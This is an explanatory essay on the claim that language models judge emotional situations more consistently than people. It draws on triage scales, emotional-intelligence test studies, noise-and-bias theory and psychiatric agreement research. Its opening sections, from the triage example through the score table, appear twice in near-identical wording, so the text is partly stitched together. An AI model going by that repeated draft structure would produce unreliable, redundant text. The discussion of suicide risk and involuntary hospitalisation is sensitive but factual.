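# Consistency and bias in AI judgements for mental health triage and mediation

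## The claim that AI judges emotional situations more consistently

People bring their distress and their quarrels to chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which run on AI systems called language models. One argument for using these systems in professional work is that they judge emotional situations more consistently than people do, because a person's judgement shifts with mood, tiredness and background, while a program has no moods. The argument matters most where somebody acts on the judgement, as in mental health triage and mediation.

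Triage is the sorting of people by how urgently they need care. In mental health, a clinician usually does this by telephone, often speaking to someone other than the patient. The *Statewide mental health triage scale* (2010), the Department of Health's guidelines for public services in Victoria, Australia, includes a training case in which a support worker named Jane rings about Alex, who is 27 and has borderline personality disorder. Alex has told Jane that she will miss today's group activities because she intends to take an overdose. Her long-term relationship ended last week. But her management plan advises staff to encourage her to seek help for herself, and notes that she has done so before.

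The clinician who takes the call has to judge Alex's need for specialist care, the risk to her and to others, and the urgency of a response, and then assign one of seven codes. Code A means calling the emergency services at once. Codes B, C and D mean a face-to-face response within two, eight and 72 hours respectively. E means a later appointment, F a referral elsewhere, and G advice only. The suggested answer for Alex is B, but two competent clinicians might disagree, because the guidelines allow a lower code where a formal plan covers behaviour typical of the person and also warn against assuming too much from past behaviour. The codes also differ between scales. On the *UK Mental Health Triage Scale* (2017), B means within four hours and C within 24, so an answer is right or wrong only against a scale that some group of clinicians has agreed on.

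In mediation, a neutral third person helps the parties settle a dispute. UNCITRAL (2021), the United Nations commission on international trade law, says the mediator should be independent and impartial and has no authority to impose a solution. In an invented example, two separated parents cannot agree where their daughter will live or who keeps the flat. The father always handled the money. The mother tells the mediator on the telephone that she just wants it over with.

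Before the first session, a family mediator in Australia must judge whether each person can negotiate freely, which can mean working out whether a parent is tired of the process or afraid of the other parent. The Attorney-General's Department's *Obligations when conducting family dispute resolution* lists the matters that may prevent free negotiation: a history of violence, the likely safety of everyone involved, unequal bargaining power (including unequal knowledge of the finances), the parties' emotional, psychological and physical health, undue influence from another person, and the risk of child abuse. A mediator who is not satisfied on these points must not go ahead, and one who becomes concerned partway through should stop. During the talks, the mediator must also judge what each parent feels and which proposal to explore next. Researchers can compare a triage code with an expert's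 code, but most of a mediator's judgements have no agreed correct answer to check against.

### How a model produces a judgement

A language model produces a judgement in response to a prompt, which is text that may include instructions, a description of the case and the conversation so far. The model computes a probability for every possible next piece of text. Software then picks one piece, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete.

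The software usually picks with some randomness, and a setting called the sampling temperature controls how much. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to 1. For example, if a model gives code B a probability of 70% and code C 30% for Alex's case at a temperature of 1, the probability of B rises to about 84% at 0.5 and falls to about 60% at 2. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of B approaches 100%.

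*Toward More Consistent Decision-Making*, a piece about automation in general, makes an older version of the consistency argument, claiming that a trained neural network, given the same input, "will produce the same output every time". This is a fair description of the probabilities, but not necessarily of the text that the software draws from them. At a temperature of 1, about three of ten identical calls about Alex would produce a C.

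### The claim and the study behind it

The best-known statement of this claim is in *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests* (Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro, 2025). The three psychologists argue that people do not always perform at their best in emotionally charged situations, because of "mood, fatigue, personal preferences, or competing demands". They distinguish maximal performance, what someone can do when trying, from typical performance, what the same person does on an ordinary day. People also sometimes misread others on purpose, when an accurate reading would hurt. Schlegel and her colleagues write that language models can deliver maximal performance "in every interaction".

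The evidence comes from ability tests of emotional intelligence, which score people's answers, unlike questionnaires in which people rate their own perceptiveness. In December 2024 and January 2025, the researchers gave five of these tests to six models: ChatGPT-4, ChatGPT-o1, Copilot 365, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3. All six are now well behind the strongest models. Each test consists of vignettes, short written cases made for a study, with a fixed set of answers to choose from. In an example from the University of Geneva's *Could AI understand emotions better than we do?*, a colleague has stolen Michael's idea and is getting the praise. Michael can argue with the colleague, talk to his superior, resent it in silence or steal an idea back. The test treats talking to his superior as the correct answer.

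Each model took each test ten times, each in a fresh conversation. The human scores came from the studies in which the developers first tried out the tests.

| Test | What the test taker must do | Models, mean correct | People, mean correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| STEM | Choose the most effective action for someone in a bad situation | 78% | 52% |
| STEU | Name the emotion a situation causes, or its cause | 78% | 60% |
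| GEMOK-Blends | Name two mixed or successive emotions | 85% | 67% |
| GECo Regulation | Choose helpful thoughts about one's own emotion at work | 86% | 56% |
| GECo Management | Choose how to deal with another person's emotion at work | 75% | 45% |

Over all five tests the models averaged 81% and the people 56%, a wide gap that I can't easily explain away. Memorisation doesn't seem to account for it. The full item lists of the first three tests are public, but copyright protects at least the items of GECo Regulation, where the gap is 30 points, wider than on any of the three public tests. The human average may be a little low. When Schlegel and colleagues later gave the original tests to 467 people online, with two of the tests shortened, those people averaged 62%, which would still leave the models well ahead.

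## The claim that AI judges emotional situations more consistently

Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, produce text by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. People bring these chatbots their distress and their quarrels. One argument for using language models in professional work is that they judge emotional situations more consistently than people do. A person's judgement, the argument goes, varies with mood, tiredness and background, while a program has no moods. The argument matters most where somebody acts on the judgement, as in mental health triage and mediation.

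Triage means sorting people by how urgently they need care. In mental health, a clinician usually does this by phone, often while speaking to someone other than the patient. The Victorian Department of Health's *Statewide mental health triage scale* (2010), the guidelines for public services in the Australian state of Victoria, includes a training case in which a support worker named Jane rings about Alex, who is 27 and has borderline personality disorder. Alex has told Jane that she will miss today's group activities because she intends to take an overdose. Alex's long-term relationship ended last week. But her management plan advises staff to encourage her to seek help herself, and notes that she has managed this before.

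The clinician who takes the call has to judge Alex's need for specialist care, the risk to her and to others, and the urgency of a response, then assign one of seven codes. Code A means calling the emergency services at once. Codes B, C and D mean a face-to-face response within two, eight and 72 hours respectively. Code E means a later appointment, F a referral elsewhere, and G advice only. The suggested code for Alex is B, but two competent clinicians might disagree, because the guidelines allow a lower code where a formal plan covers behaviour typical of the person and also warn against assuming too much from past behaviour. The *UK Mental Health Triage Scale* (2017) defines the codes differently, with B meaning within four hours and C within 24, so an answer is right or wrong only against a scale that some group of clinicians has agreed on.

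In mediation, a neutral third person helps the parties settle a dispute. The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL, 2021) says the mediator should be independent and impartial and has no authority to impose a solution. In an invented example, two separated parents cannot agree where their daughter will live or who keeps the flat. The father always handled the money. The mother tells the mediator on the phone that she just wants it over with.

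Before the first session, a family mediator in Australia must judge whether each person can negotiate freely, which can mean working out whether a parent is tired of the process or afraid of the other parent. The Attorney-General's Department's *Obligations when conducting family dispute resolution* lists the matters to consider: a history of violence, the likely safety of everyone involved, unequal bargaining power (including unequal knowledge of the finances), the parties' emotional, psychological and physical health, undue influence from another person, and the risk of child abuse. A practitioner who is not satisfied on these points must not go ahead, and one who changes their mind partway through should stop. During the sessions, the mediator must also judge things like what each parent feels and which proposal to explore next. Researchers can compare a triage code with an expert's code,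 but most of a mediator's judgements have no reference answer to compare them with.

### How a model produces a judgement

People ask a language model for a judgement by giving it a text called a prompt, which may include instructions, a description of the case and the conversation so far. The model computes a probability for every possible next piece of text. Software then picks one piece and adds it to the text, and both steps repeat until the answer is complete.

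The picking usually involves chance, and a setting called the sampling temperature controls how much. The software in effect raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Suppose a model that has read Alex's case gives code B a probability of 70% and code C 30% at a temperature of 1. At 0.5, the probability of B rises to about 84%, and at 2 it falls to about 60%. At zero, the software picks the most likely option, B.

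*Toward More Consistent Decision-Making*, a piece about automation in general, makes an older version of the consistency argument. It holds that a trained neural network, given the same input, "will produce the same output every time". That is a fair description of the probabilities, but not necessarily of the text that the software draws from them. At a temperature of 1, ten identical calls about Alex would produce about three Cs.

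### The study behind the claim

A prominent version of this claim appears in *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests* (Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro, 2025). The three psychologists distinguish maximal performance, what someone can do when trying, from typical performance, what the same person usually does. They argue that people do not always perform at their best in emotionally charged situations, because of "mood, fatigue, personal preferences, or competing demands", and that people sometimes even misread others on purpose. AI systems like ChatGPT-4, they write, can deliver maximal performance "in every interaction".

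The evidence comes from ability tests of emotional intelligence, which score answers as right or wrong instead of asking people how perceptive they think they are. In December 2024 and January 2025, the researchers gave five such tests to six models: ChatGPT-4, ChatGPT-o1, Copilot 365, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3. All six are now well behind the strongest models. The tests consist of vignettes, which are short cases written for a study, with a fixed set of answers to choose from. In one example from the University of Geneva's *Could AI understand emotions better than we do?*, a colleague has stolen Michael's idea and is being praised for it. Michael can argue with the colleague, talk to his superior, resent it in silence or steal an idea back. The test counts talking to his superior as correct.

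Each model took each test ten times, each time in a new conversation. The human scores came from the test developers' original validation studies.

| Test | What the test taker must do | Models, mean score | People, mean score |
|---|---|---|---|
| STEM | Choose the most effective action for someone in a bad situation | 78% | 52% |
| STEU | Name the emotion a situation causes, or the cause of an emotion | 78% | 60% |
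| GEMOK-Blends | Name two mixed or successive emotions | 85% | 67% |
| GECo Regulation | Choose helpful thoughts about one's own emotion at work | 86% | 56% |
| GECo Management | Choose how to deal with another person's emotion at work | 75% | 45% |

Across all five tests, the models averaged 81% and people averaged 56%. Memorisation does not seem to explain the gap. The full item lists of the first three tests are public, but copyright protects the items of GECo Regulation, where the gap is 30 points, wider than on any of the three public tests. The human baseline may be a little low. When Schlegel and colleagues later recruited 467 people online and gave each of them one of the original tests, two of which were shortened, the average was 62%, still well below the models' average.

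There is less evidence on consistency than on accuracy. Over the ten runs, each model's standard deviation on a test (roughly, how far a typical run was from that model's average) was between 0 and 7 percentage points. On a 20-item test, 7 points is between one and two items. A steady total does not prove that a model repeated its answers, because it could miss different items each time. But a test taker with an independent 75% chance of answering each of the 20 items in GECo Management correctly would have a standard deviation of almost 10 points. Every model's was lower, so a good part of their answers must have been stable. DeepSeek V3 scored exactly 85% on that test in all ten runs, which means it missed three items every time, presumably the same three.

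These small figures are not directly comparable with the human ones. The standard deviation of 18 points in people's GECo Management scores measures the spread among 149 different people, gifted and ungifted, each tested once, while the models' figure measures how much one model's scores vary when it repeats the test. A fair comparison would retest the same people in different moods and at different levels of tiredness. The study did not do this, and the remark about mood and fatigue rests on earlier research into human performance.

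The six models also agreed with one another. Their intraclass correlation, a measure of agreement explained below, was .88 over 105 items, and they tended to succeed and fail on the same items.

The study also did not include a real conversation, a triage decision or a live dispute. In a post about their work, *Can Large Language Models reason about emotions like humans?*, the researchers leave open how models would handle "the messiness of real-life interactions". They also point out that the tests came from Australia and Switzerland, and that the models were trained mostly on Western text. Experts set the answer key for STEM, and the key for GECo Management came from a theory of conflict management, so a high score means close agreement with those experts and that theory. An answer the key marks as correct, such as going to the boss about a stolen idea, may be poor advice in some workplaces.

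These reservations still apply to later models. Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented*, tested nine models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, on 480 items in Chinese and English. The items differ from those in the 2025 study, so the percentages cannot be compared directly, but the scores were very uneven. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest average on the tasks with a correct answer, at 64% in Chinese and 57% in English. On hidden emotions, which a person feels but does not openly show, no model scored above 39% in English. In the task closest to triage, models rated the severity of a psychological crisis on five levels. Scores in Chinese ranged from 34% to 77%, and most models rated the danger too high when the signals conflicted, as with a user who was fed up with work but looking forward to a holiday.

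### Noise, bias and the four parts of the claim

The usual terms for this subject come from *Noise*, a book by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein that *Precision in the Face of Noise* (Wahid, Fuller and Fuentes, 2024) summarises for cancer doctors. Bias is error that leans in one direction, either across all cases or against one group. Noise is unwanted variation between judgements of the same case. Some noise comes from fixed differences between judges, as when one triage clinician rates every caller as more urgent than a colleague would. Some comes from the way a judge reacts to particular cases, for instance to any mention of alcohol. Occasion noise is variation within one judge from one time to another, including the effects of mood and fatigue. For example, a clinician might code Alex's call B on Monday morning but C at the end of a night shift. Schlegel and colleagues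 expect a model to remove this part of noise.

The word "unwanted" matters in that definition. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) examined how mental health experts rate AI responses and traced their disagreements partly to competing clinical philosophies. Two clinicians who differ over how far to let Alex take responsibility for herself may each have a reason, so removing the difference means choosing one view over the other.

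People who repeat the consistency claim often run several statements together:

1. A model gives the same answer when it meets the same case again.
2. Emotion that has no bearing on the case does not change the answer.
3. The culture of the people involved does not change the answer.
4. This steadiness makes decisions better or fairer.

Repetition is the easiest to check. One runs the same prompt many times and counts the answers.

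A counterfactual test, which gives a model the same case twice with one detail changed, can show whether irrelevant emotion affects its judgement. *The Effect of Emotional Context on Large Language Models' Endorsement* (2026) added distress to otherwise identical requests and found that, on average, models endorsed premature decisions more strongly. So a system without moods can still respond to the mood of the text it receives. It is hard to decide which emotions are irrelevant, because a caller's despair is evidence of risk, while anger about a long wait on hold probably isn't.

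Schlegel and colleagues do not claim that AI judges consistently across cultures, and they warn that answers considered correct in the West may be wrong elsewhere. Giving the same answer across cultures may also be the wrong goal, because a good judge's answer should change when culture bears on the case, and only then. In another of the Victorian training cases, an Indigenous elder rings about Riley, a 17-year-old who has stopped looking after himself and hears his dead grandmother calling him to join her. A clinician who ignored Riley's background would treat him like everyone else, but might well understand him worse.

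Whether a service should care about AI's consistency depends on whether it leads to better or fairer decisions. The claim that it does has some merit. The Victorian Department of Health names consistency as a principle of triage: callers should get a similar response wherever they live and whichever clinician answers. *Can Digital Tools Fix Bias in Mental Health Triage?* (Rush, 2026) reports that health services under pressure are adopting algorithmic tools for this reason. It also quotes Saravanan Thirumalai Thangarajan, a visiting scientist at Harvard's school of public health, who argues that AI triage tools for children's mental health do not neutralise bias: "They can industrialize it." Many such tools treat a child's past use of health care as a sign of need, when past use partly reflects who could get care at all. Thangarajan was speaking of triage models in general, not chatbots,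 but his concern also applies to chatbots because a single model that serves thousands of callers can make the same mistake everywhere at once.

### Measuring steadiness and correctness

Repeatability is how often a judge gives the same answer when shown the same case again. Agreement between raters is how often different judges give the same answer to the same case. Measuring correctness requires comparing answers with a reference judgement, usually one agreed on by a panel of experts. Over-triage is rating a case as more urgent than the reference, and under-triage is rating it as less urgent.

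Raw percentages of agreement can flatter. Suppose two nurses sort 100 calls into urgent and not urgent, each marks 20 as urgent, and they agree on 80 of the 100. Two people who marked 20% of calls at random would agree on 68 of them anyway (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68). Kappa corrects for this. It is the agreement beyond chance, divided by the most that was possible beyond chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

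That gives the nurses a kappa of (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.38. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. When categories are ordered, as triage codes are, researchers often use a weighted kappa, which treats confusing A with D as a larger error than confusing A with B.

The usual measure of consistency for ratings on a numerical scale is the intraclass correlation, the share of all variation in the ratings that comes from real differences between cases rather than from the raters or the repeats. If the variance between cases is 8 and the variance among ratings of the same case is 2, the intraclass correlation is 8 / (8 + 2), or 0.8. The figure also depends on the mix of cases. If the same raters judged a set of more similar calls, with a variance between cases of only 2, it would drop to 0.5 even though the variance among ratings of the same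 call was still 2.

These numbers can show that a judge is right only if one side of the comparison is a sound reference. For example, a judge might rate every call one step too low. Given 30 calls, ten each with the reference codes B, C and D, it codes them C, D and E. If it gives the same codes the next day, its repeatability is 100% and the kappa between the two days is 1. A second copy of the judge would also agree with the first on every call. But none of its codes match the reference codes, and its kappa against them is about −0.29. On the Victorian scale, a caller who should be seen within two hours may wait eight.

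*Toward Cultural Alignment* (2026), a study of AI-generated stories in five African communities, provides a similar example. Researchers had a language model mark and label passages in the stories three times with identical settings. They measured overlap using F1, on which 1 is a perfect match. In Hausa, the runs scored 0.82 against one another on the passages marked. Against the human annotators, the model scored 0.08 under the strictest matching and 0.46 on the most lenient of three measures. The human annotators agreed with one another much less than the model's runs did, so some of the gap between the model and the annotators may be noise in the human labels.

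## How much human judgement varies, and why

Studies show that people's judgements of the same case vary a great deal, but mood may not be the main reason.

The best-known measurements come from criminal courts. In *Sentence Decisionmaking* (Clancy, Bartolomeo and colleagues, 1981), 208 US federal judges chose sentences for the same 16 written cases. Two randomly chosen judges differed by more than 3.5 years on average for the same crime, when the mean sentence was seven years. Kahneman (2021), in *Bias Is a Big Problem. But So Is 'Noise'*, points out that the cases contained only relevant information, so closer agreement might have been expected. People inside an organisation tend not to notice variation on this scale. Executives at an insurance company expected their underwriters to disagree a little over premiums, but the actual disagreement was five times what they expected, according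 to Next Big Idea Club's *Noise*, a summary of the book by Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein.

The book calls the fixed differences between judges level noise, and their differing reactions to particular cases pattern noise. Part of the pattern noise is stable and the rest is occasion noise. The parts add up as squares:

system noise² = level noise² + stable pattern noise² + occasion noise²

For the 16 cases, Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein put level noise at about 2.4 years and pattern noise, including occasion noise, at about the same. The total is √(2.4² + 2.4²), or about 3.4 years. Each judge sentenced each case only once, so nobody can tell how much of the pattern noise was occasion noise. But because the components are squared before they are added, removing a small one lowers the total very little. If occasion noise made up a third of the squared pattern noise, removing it would lower the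 total only from 3.4 years to 3.1.

This matters for the consistency claim, which is mostly about moods and tiredness. A service that replaced all its clinicians with one model would also remove level noise and stable pattern noise, but only because the same model would make every judgement.

Doherty, Stewart and Holzworth (2021), in *"Noise" and Social Judgment Theory*, describe an older way to separate the steady part of someone's judgement from the rest. Researchers collect one person's judgements of many cases and fit an equation that predicts them from the facts of each case. The correlation between the predictions and the actual judgements, R, indicates how consistently the person applies a policy. In one of their examples, 16 insurance managers judged 200 case files as if they were hiring, and their R values ran from .45 to .70. For two people who judge the same cases, agreement is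 roughly

agreement ≈ G × R₁ × R₂

where G is the similarity of their two policies. So two managers with identical policies and an R of .6 each would still correlate at only .36, and each might well conclude that the other had different priorities. The equation probably exaggerates the inconsistency somewhat. A simple one misses any rule in which one fact matters only in combination with another, and counts the result as inconsistency.

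### Agreement among psychiatrists

Psychiatrists often disagree about a diagnosis even after both have met the patient. In the field trials for DSM-5, the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual, Regier, Narrow and colleagues (2013) had two clinicians interview the same patient separately, between four hours and two weeks apart. Kappa was 0.67 for post-traumatic stress disorder, 0.54 for borderline personality disorder (Alex's diagnosis) and 0.46 for schizophrenia, but 0.28 for major depression and 0.20 for generalised anxiety disorder. Some of this disagreement may come from the patients, who can feel different a week later or tell the second clinician something they kept from the first.

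Written cases avoid that problem because every clinician gets the same facts. For *Identifying psychiatrist characteristics associated with likelihood of recommending involuntary hospitalization for patients*, Lavie, Lee and Jacobson (2026) asked 246 psychiatrists and trainees at eight US academic departments whether they would admit or discharge the patients in vignettes of psychiatric emergencies. Two of the vignettes had a clear answer, and only one respondent got either wrong. On the five difficult vignettes that made up the main score, the average respondent admitted 48% of the patients, but some admitted none and others admitted all five.

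Some psychiatrists may be generally stricter than others, as those extremes suggest, but this probably explains only a modest part of the spread. With only five cases, the standard deviation of their admission rates would be about 22 percentage points even if every psychiatrist had the same 48% chance of admitting each patient, and the actual figure was 25. More of the spread probably comes from how psychiatrists reacted to individual cases, or how they happened to decide that day.

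Fully trained psychiatrists who worked on inpatient wards admitted more of the patients, and those in dedicated psychiatric emergency services admitted fewer. Those who believed more strongly in the benefits of involuntary hospitalisation also admitted more, although the correlation was moderate (.32). Age, gender, ethnicity and years in practice made no detectable difference. Only 31% of the people who received the survey gave usable answers, so the sample may not represent even these eight departments.

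Clinicians also often disagree about real patients. In *Factors Affecting the Agreement Between Emergency Psychiatrists and General Practitioners*, psychiatrists declined to confirm 66 of the 189 involuntary hospitalisations that general practitioners had requested. Of those 66 patients, 42 had tested positive for alcohol, compared with 13 of the 123 whose hospitalisation was confirmed. This could be pattern noise, with the two kinds of doctor reacting differently to alcohol, or some patients may have sobered up between the two examinations, in which case both doctors may have been right at the time.

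A fixed list of questions may help clinicians agree more. In *Interrater reliability of the violence risk assessment checklist for youth*, 163 staff in Norway and Sweden used one to rate three written cases. They agreed well on whether the overall risk of violence was low, moderate or high. According to *Predictive accuracy of the Violence Risk Assessment Checklist for Youth*, a later study of the same checklist, these staff agreed much less on some individual items, particularly severe mental health symptoms. People can evidently reach the same overall rating for different reasons, and in triage the reasons affect whom a service sends and what that person should look out for. Three cases are also too few to show how the checklist would perform across a normal week's patients.

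### Patients whose care depends on the doctor

None of these studies shows how the disagreement affects patients. Emanuel, Welle and Bolotnyy (*A Danger to Self and Others*, 2025) estimated this for involuntary hospitalisation in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh.

The process there often begins with something close to telephone triage, in which a relative or other worried person phones a public hotline and a government delegate decides whether the patient must go to an emergency department for examination. Among the 27 delegates who had heard more than 100 such calls, some approved 73% and others 95%. A physician then examines the patient, normally within two hours of arrival, and can order a stay of up to five days. The researchers studied 16,630 first examinations of adults under 65 by 424 physicians at 14 hospitals between June 2014 and the end of 2023. The physicians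 hospitalised 78% of patients overall, but the rate was 64% for a physician at the 5th percentile and 93% for one at the 95th.

Most of that gap seems to be real, though some of it could be luck, since the average physician in the sample examined only 39 of these patients. When a physician's hospitalisation rate for other patients was 10 percentage points higher, the next patient's chance of hospitalisation was about 8.3 points higher. If the gap were mostly luck, a physician's record with other patients would not help to predict what happened to the next one.

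The researchers treated these differences as a natural experiment. A physician who finishes one case takes the most urgent case waiting, so chance largely determines whether a patient gets a strict or a lenient physician. To check this, they tested whether patients' recorded characteristics predicted how strict their physician was, and found no significant relationship. They compared only patients who arrived at the same hospital, in the same month and at the same time of day, and so could have met the same group of physicians.

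To illustrate the calculation with invented numbers, suppose a strict physician hospitalises 90 of every 100 patients and a lenient colleague hospitalises 70 of 100 similar patients. If the strict physician's group has 0.2 more deaths per 100 patients, attributing those deaths to the 20 extra hospitalisations gives one extra death per 100 extra hospitalisations. Economists call this an instrumental variables estimate. It applies only to patients whom some physicians would hospitalise and others would release, which the researchers estimate is about 43% of the sample. It doesn't apply to patients in such obvious danger that every physician would hospitalise them.

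For the borderline patients, hospitalisation raised the chance of death by suicide or overdose within three months by 1.0 percentage point, from a baseline of 1.1%, and the chance of a violent crime charge by 2.6 points, from a baseline of 3.3%. Lost work and housing may explain part of this. Earnings fell by $1,128 in the following quarter, about 19% of what employed patients had been earning, and more people who had not recently stayed in a homeless shelter began to use one. The researchers found no meaningful improvement in patients' use of outpatient care or medication to offset the disruption.

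The result is surprising and has drawn criticism. deBoer, in *The New York Fed's New Involuntary Commitment Paper is Methodologically Shaky*, doubts both that patients get their physicians at random and that physicians affect outcomes only through the decision to hospitalise. The check on patient characteristics partly answers the first objection, although it cannot rule out differences that nobody recorded. The second is harder to dismiss. A lenient physician might also be better at calming people down or at persuading a family to stay with them overnight, and the method would then count the benefit as an effect of the release. Emanuel and colleagues concede that nobody can test this assumption directly, but they show that other physicians handle the inpatient care, and that strict and lenient physicians' patients were about equally likely to have their stays extended.

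Allegheny County may also be unusual. In 2012 a man with a history of involuntary hospitalisation shot people at a Pittsburgh psychiatric hospital, and the researchers think this made physicians there more cautious. Where physicians hospitalise fewer people, the borderline patients are probably more ill and might benefit from a stay. Still, the study gives a reason not to treat consistency as the goal. A system that hospitalised every borderline patient in the county would be consistent but, if these estimates are right, would do more harm than the inconsistent physicians did.

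### Mood and tiredness

Professionals' moods can affect their judgement, sometimes for the better. Estrada, Isen and Young (1997) gave some of 44 physicians a small present of sweets before asking them to think aloud about a patient with liver disease. The physicians who got the sweets considered the correct diagnosis earlier and clung less to their first ideas. The study was an experiment on clinicians, but it was very small and used a written case rather than a real patient.

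Larger studies rely on records of ordinary work. *Time of Day and the Decision to Prescribe Antibiotics* (Linder et al., 2014) examined more than 20,000 visits for respiratory infections. The odds that a clinician would prescribe antibiotics were 26% higher in the fourth hour of a session than in the first. This may be because clinicians get tired and it is easier to write a prescription than to explain why the patient doesn't need one, but patients who come late in a session might also differ from those who come early. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein cite a study of 1.5 million court cases, which found that judges passed tougher sentences on days after the local football team lost than on days after it won. Football results are hard to connect with the merits of a case, so this is better evidence that mood affects judgement, but with that many cases even a tiny effect would show up clearly.

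The most famous and most disputed evidence comes from *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011), which analysed 1,112 rulings by eight Israeli judges, mostly on prisoners' parole requests. Two meal breaks divided each day into three sessions. The judges granted about 65% of requests at the start of each session and almost none by the end. Many people have taken this as proof that judges default to refusing requests when they are hungry or tired.

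Weinshall-Margel and Shapard (2011) replied that the order of cases was not random. The parole board tried to finish all prisoners from one prison before a break, and within each group the prisoners without a lawyer usually went last. Those prisoners succeeded much less often than prisoners with lawyers, so the approval rate would fall towards each break even if the judges never got hungry. Danziger and colleagues answered that the pattern remained after they took legal representation into account. Glöckner (2016), in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited*, then pointed out that favourable rulings take longer than refusals. If judges avoid starting a case that looks long just before a break, the last cases before each break will mostly be quick refusals. Glöckner's simulations showed that this kind of planning could produce a good part of the drop.

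A fall from 65% to almost nothing was always hard to believe as an effect of hunger alone. If hunger affected experienced judges that much, offices and hospitals would stop functioning every day before lunch. Tiredness may still have affected the rulings, but the study cannot show by how much. None of these studies measures how much one triage clinician's codes change between Monday morning and the end of a night shift, which is the evidence required to support the consistency claim.

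### Culture, training and law

Clinicians from different countries can diagnose the same person with different illnesses. Around 1970, Kendell, Cooper and colleagues showed American and British psychiatrists the same filmed interviews. One patient was a young man from Brooklyn, and 69% of the Americans diagnosed him with schizophrenia, compared with 2% of the British. The Americans had learned a much broader definition of the illness than the British. Stricter diagnostic criteria have since narrowed the gap, but the study shows that an apparent cultural difference may be a difference in training, which people can change.

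Attitudes to involuntary treatment also vary. Lavie and colleagues cite a survey in which mental health professionals in Taiwan and China viewed involuntary hospitalisation more favourably than those in England, Wales and New Zealand. The survey measured opinions, and the same people might have agreed more closely about an actual patient.

Even a large difference in decisions may have little to do with the clinicians. Across 25 US states, the highest rate of involuntary hospitalisation was 33 times the lowest. Laws, bed numbers and alternatives to hospital all differ from place to place. In Italy, the mayor of the patient's municipality must formally authorise an involuntary admission. In parts of Canada, doctors cannot admit people against their will if they have the capacity to make their own decisions, even if they are dangerous. A psychiatrist who decided consistently across all these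 places would break the law in some of them.

### Mediators and the people in dispute

Mediators are harder to compare than psychiatrists. The parties respond to what the mediator says, so no two mediators handle quite the same dispute. Most of the evidence on partiality comes from close study of real sessions or from their results.

Greatbatch and Dingwall (1989), in *Selective Facilitation*, analysed a recording of an English divorce mediation in detail. The mediator never openly took a side, but gave the parties more chances to discuss one outcome than to develop the alternatives, which pushed them towards it. One session cannot show how common this is, but it does show that a mediator can sound neutral while favouring an outcome. In small-claims mediation in New Mexico, LaFree and Rack (1996) found that claimants from ethnic minorities tended to recover less money than white claimants,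 mainly where at least one mediator was white. The amounts alone do not show whether the mediators steered these cases differently or the claimants bargained differently in front of them.

The parties' own judgement varies too, which can prolong a dispute. Doherty and colleagues describe a 1973 experiment by Balke, Hammond and Meyer, who had negotiators re-enact the talks over a three-month strike at the Dow Chemical Company. Three negotiators from each side rated 25 possible contracts, which differed in length, wage increase, the number and use of operators, and how many strikers would get their jobs back. They also stated how much weight they gave each issue and how much they thought a counterpart gave it. Their stated weights did not match their ratings very well. They had known one another for years and felt sure they understood their opponents' priorities, but they were wrong about those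 too.

In 1976 the psychologist Berndt Brehmer explained why inconsistent judgement does damage in negotiation. When a negotiator's choices don't match their words, the other side usually suspects a hidden motive rather than ordinary inconsistency. A mother who tells her mediator that she just wants it over with, and then fights over the flat, may seem to be playing games when she hasn't worked out how much the flat matters to her. A mediator who is equally unsure of their own priorities will find this hard to notice, and experts are often bad at describing how they make judgements.

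### Which differences are errors

Some variation is plainly a mistake. The US Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration, which regulates trucking companies, found that identical violations could bring different fines depending on the region and the investigator. Nobody defended these differences, and Doherty and colleagues report that the agency brought its investigators together in 2005 to address them.

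Stable differences between experts are harder to classify. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein count them as noise. Doherty and colleagues prefer to call them judgement policies, because they reflect a person's goals, values, training and experience, and often represent honest differences of opinion. They have some evidence that people can recognise their own policies. In one study, 40 accounting students rated 160 imaginary job offers, and the researchers calculated how much weight each student gave to 19 features of a job. Eleven of the students later tried to pick out their own set of weights from all 40, and seven succeeded, which would almost never happen by random guessing.

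Not every clinician's policy is a good one. A psychiatrist who admits fewer people after working in an emergency service may know more about how such patients fare at home, or may just have got used to risk. Callers can't choose which clinician picks up the phone, so it is unfair for the response to depend on that clinician's philosophy, even a respectable one. It also matters which policy a service keeps, since the stricter one in Allegheny County seems to have been worse for patients whose cases were borderline. Occasion noise is easier to condemn, because if neither Alex nor the facts have changed, a clinician has no good reason to give her a different code at the end of a night shift.

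Judgements without noise can still be inaccurate, because bias also adds to error. Wahid and colleagues give the standard formula for total error as bias² + noise². Slides from the National Academies give an example with two sets of estimates, one with a bias of 3.16 and no noise, the other with a noise of 3.16 and no bias. The total error is 10 in both. Replacing the noisy judge with the biased one would make the estimates perfectly consistent but no more accurate.

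A group of judges can also be consistent but biased. In *Decision System Engineering*, Arbuzov (2026) calculates the effect of averaging scores from twelve judges with very similar training. If the correlation between their individual biases is 0.9, averaging removes those biases only about as well as 1.1 independent judges would, while the random part of the error falls to 29% of one judge's. The American psychiatrists who watched the young man from Brooklyn mostly agreed with one another, so a second American opinion would probably have confirmed the first.

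## Whether a model repeats its answer to the same case

Language models usually repeat their answer when given the same case again, but in tests their answers have changed often enough to matter for triage. The changes come partly from how the software picks words and partly from how companies run their servers.

### Why the same input can produce different answers

Much of the variation comes from the random picking described earlier. Its effect can grow as a reply gets longer, because each piece of text the software picks becomes part of the input for the next. If a reply happens to open with Alex's planned overdose, it may end in a different code than if it had opened with her management plan.

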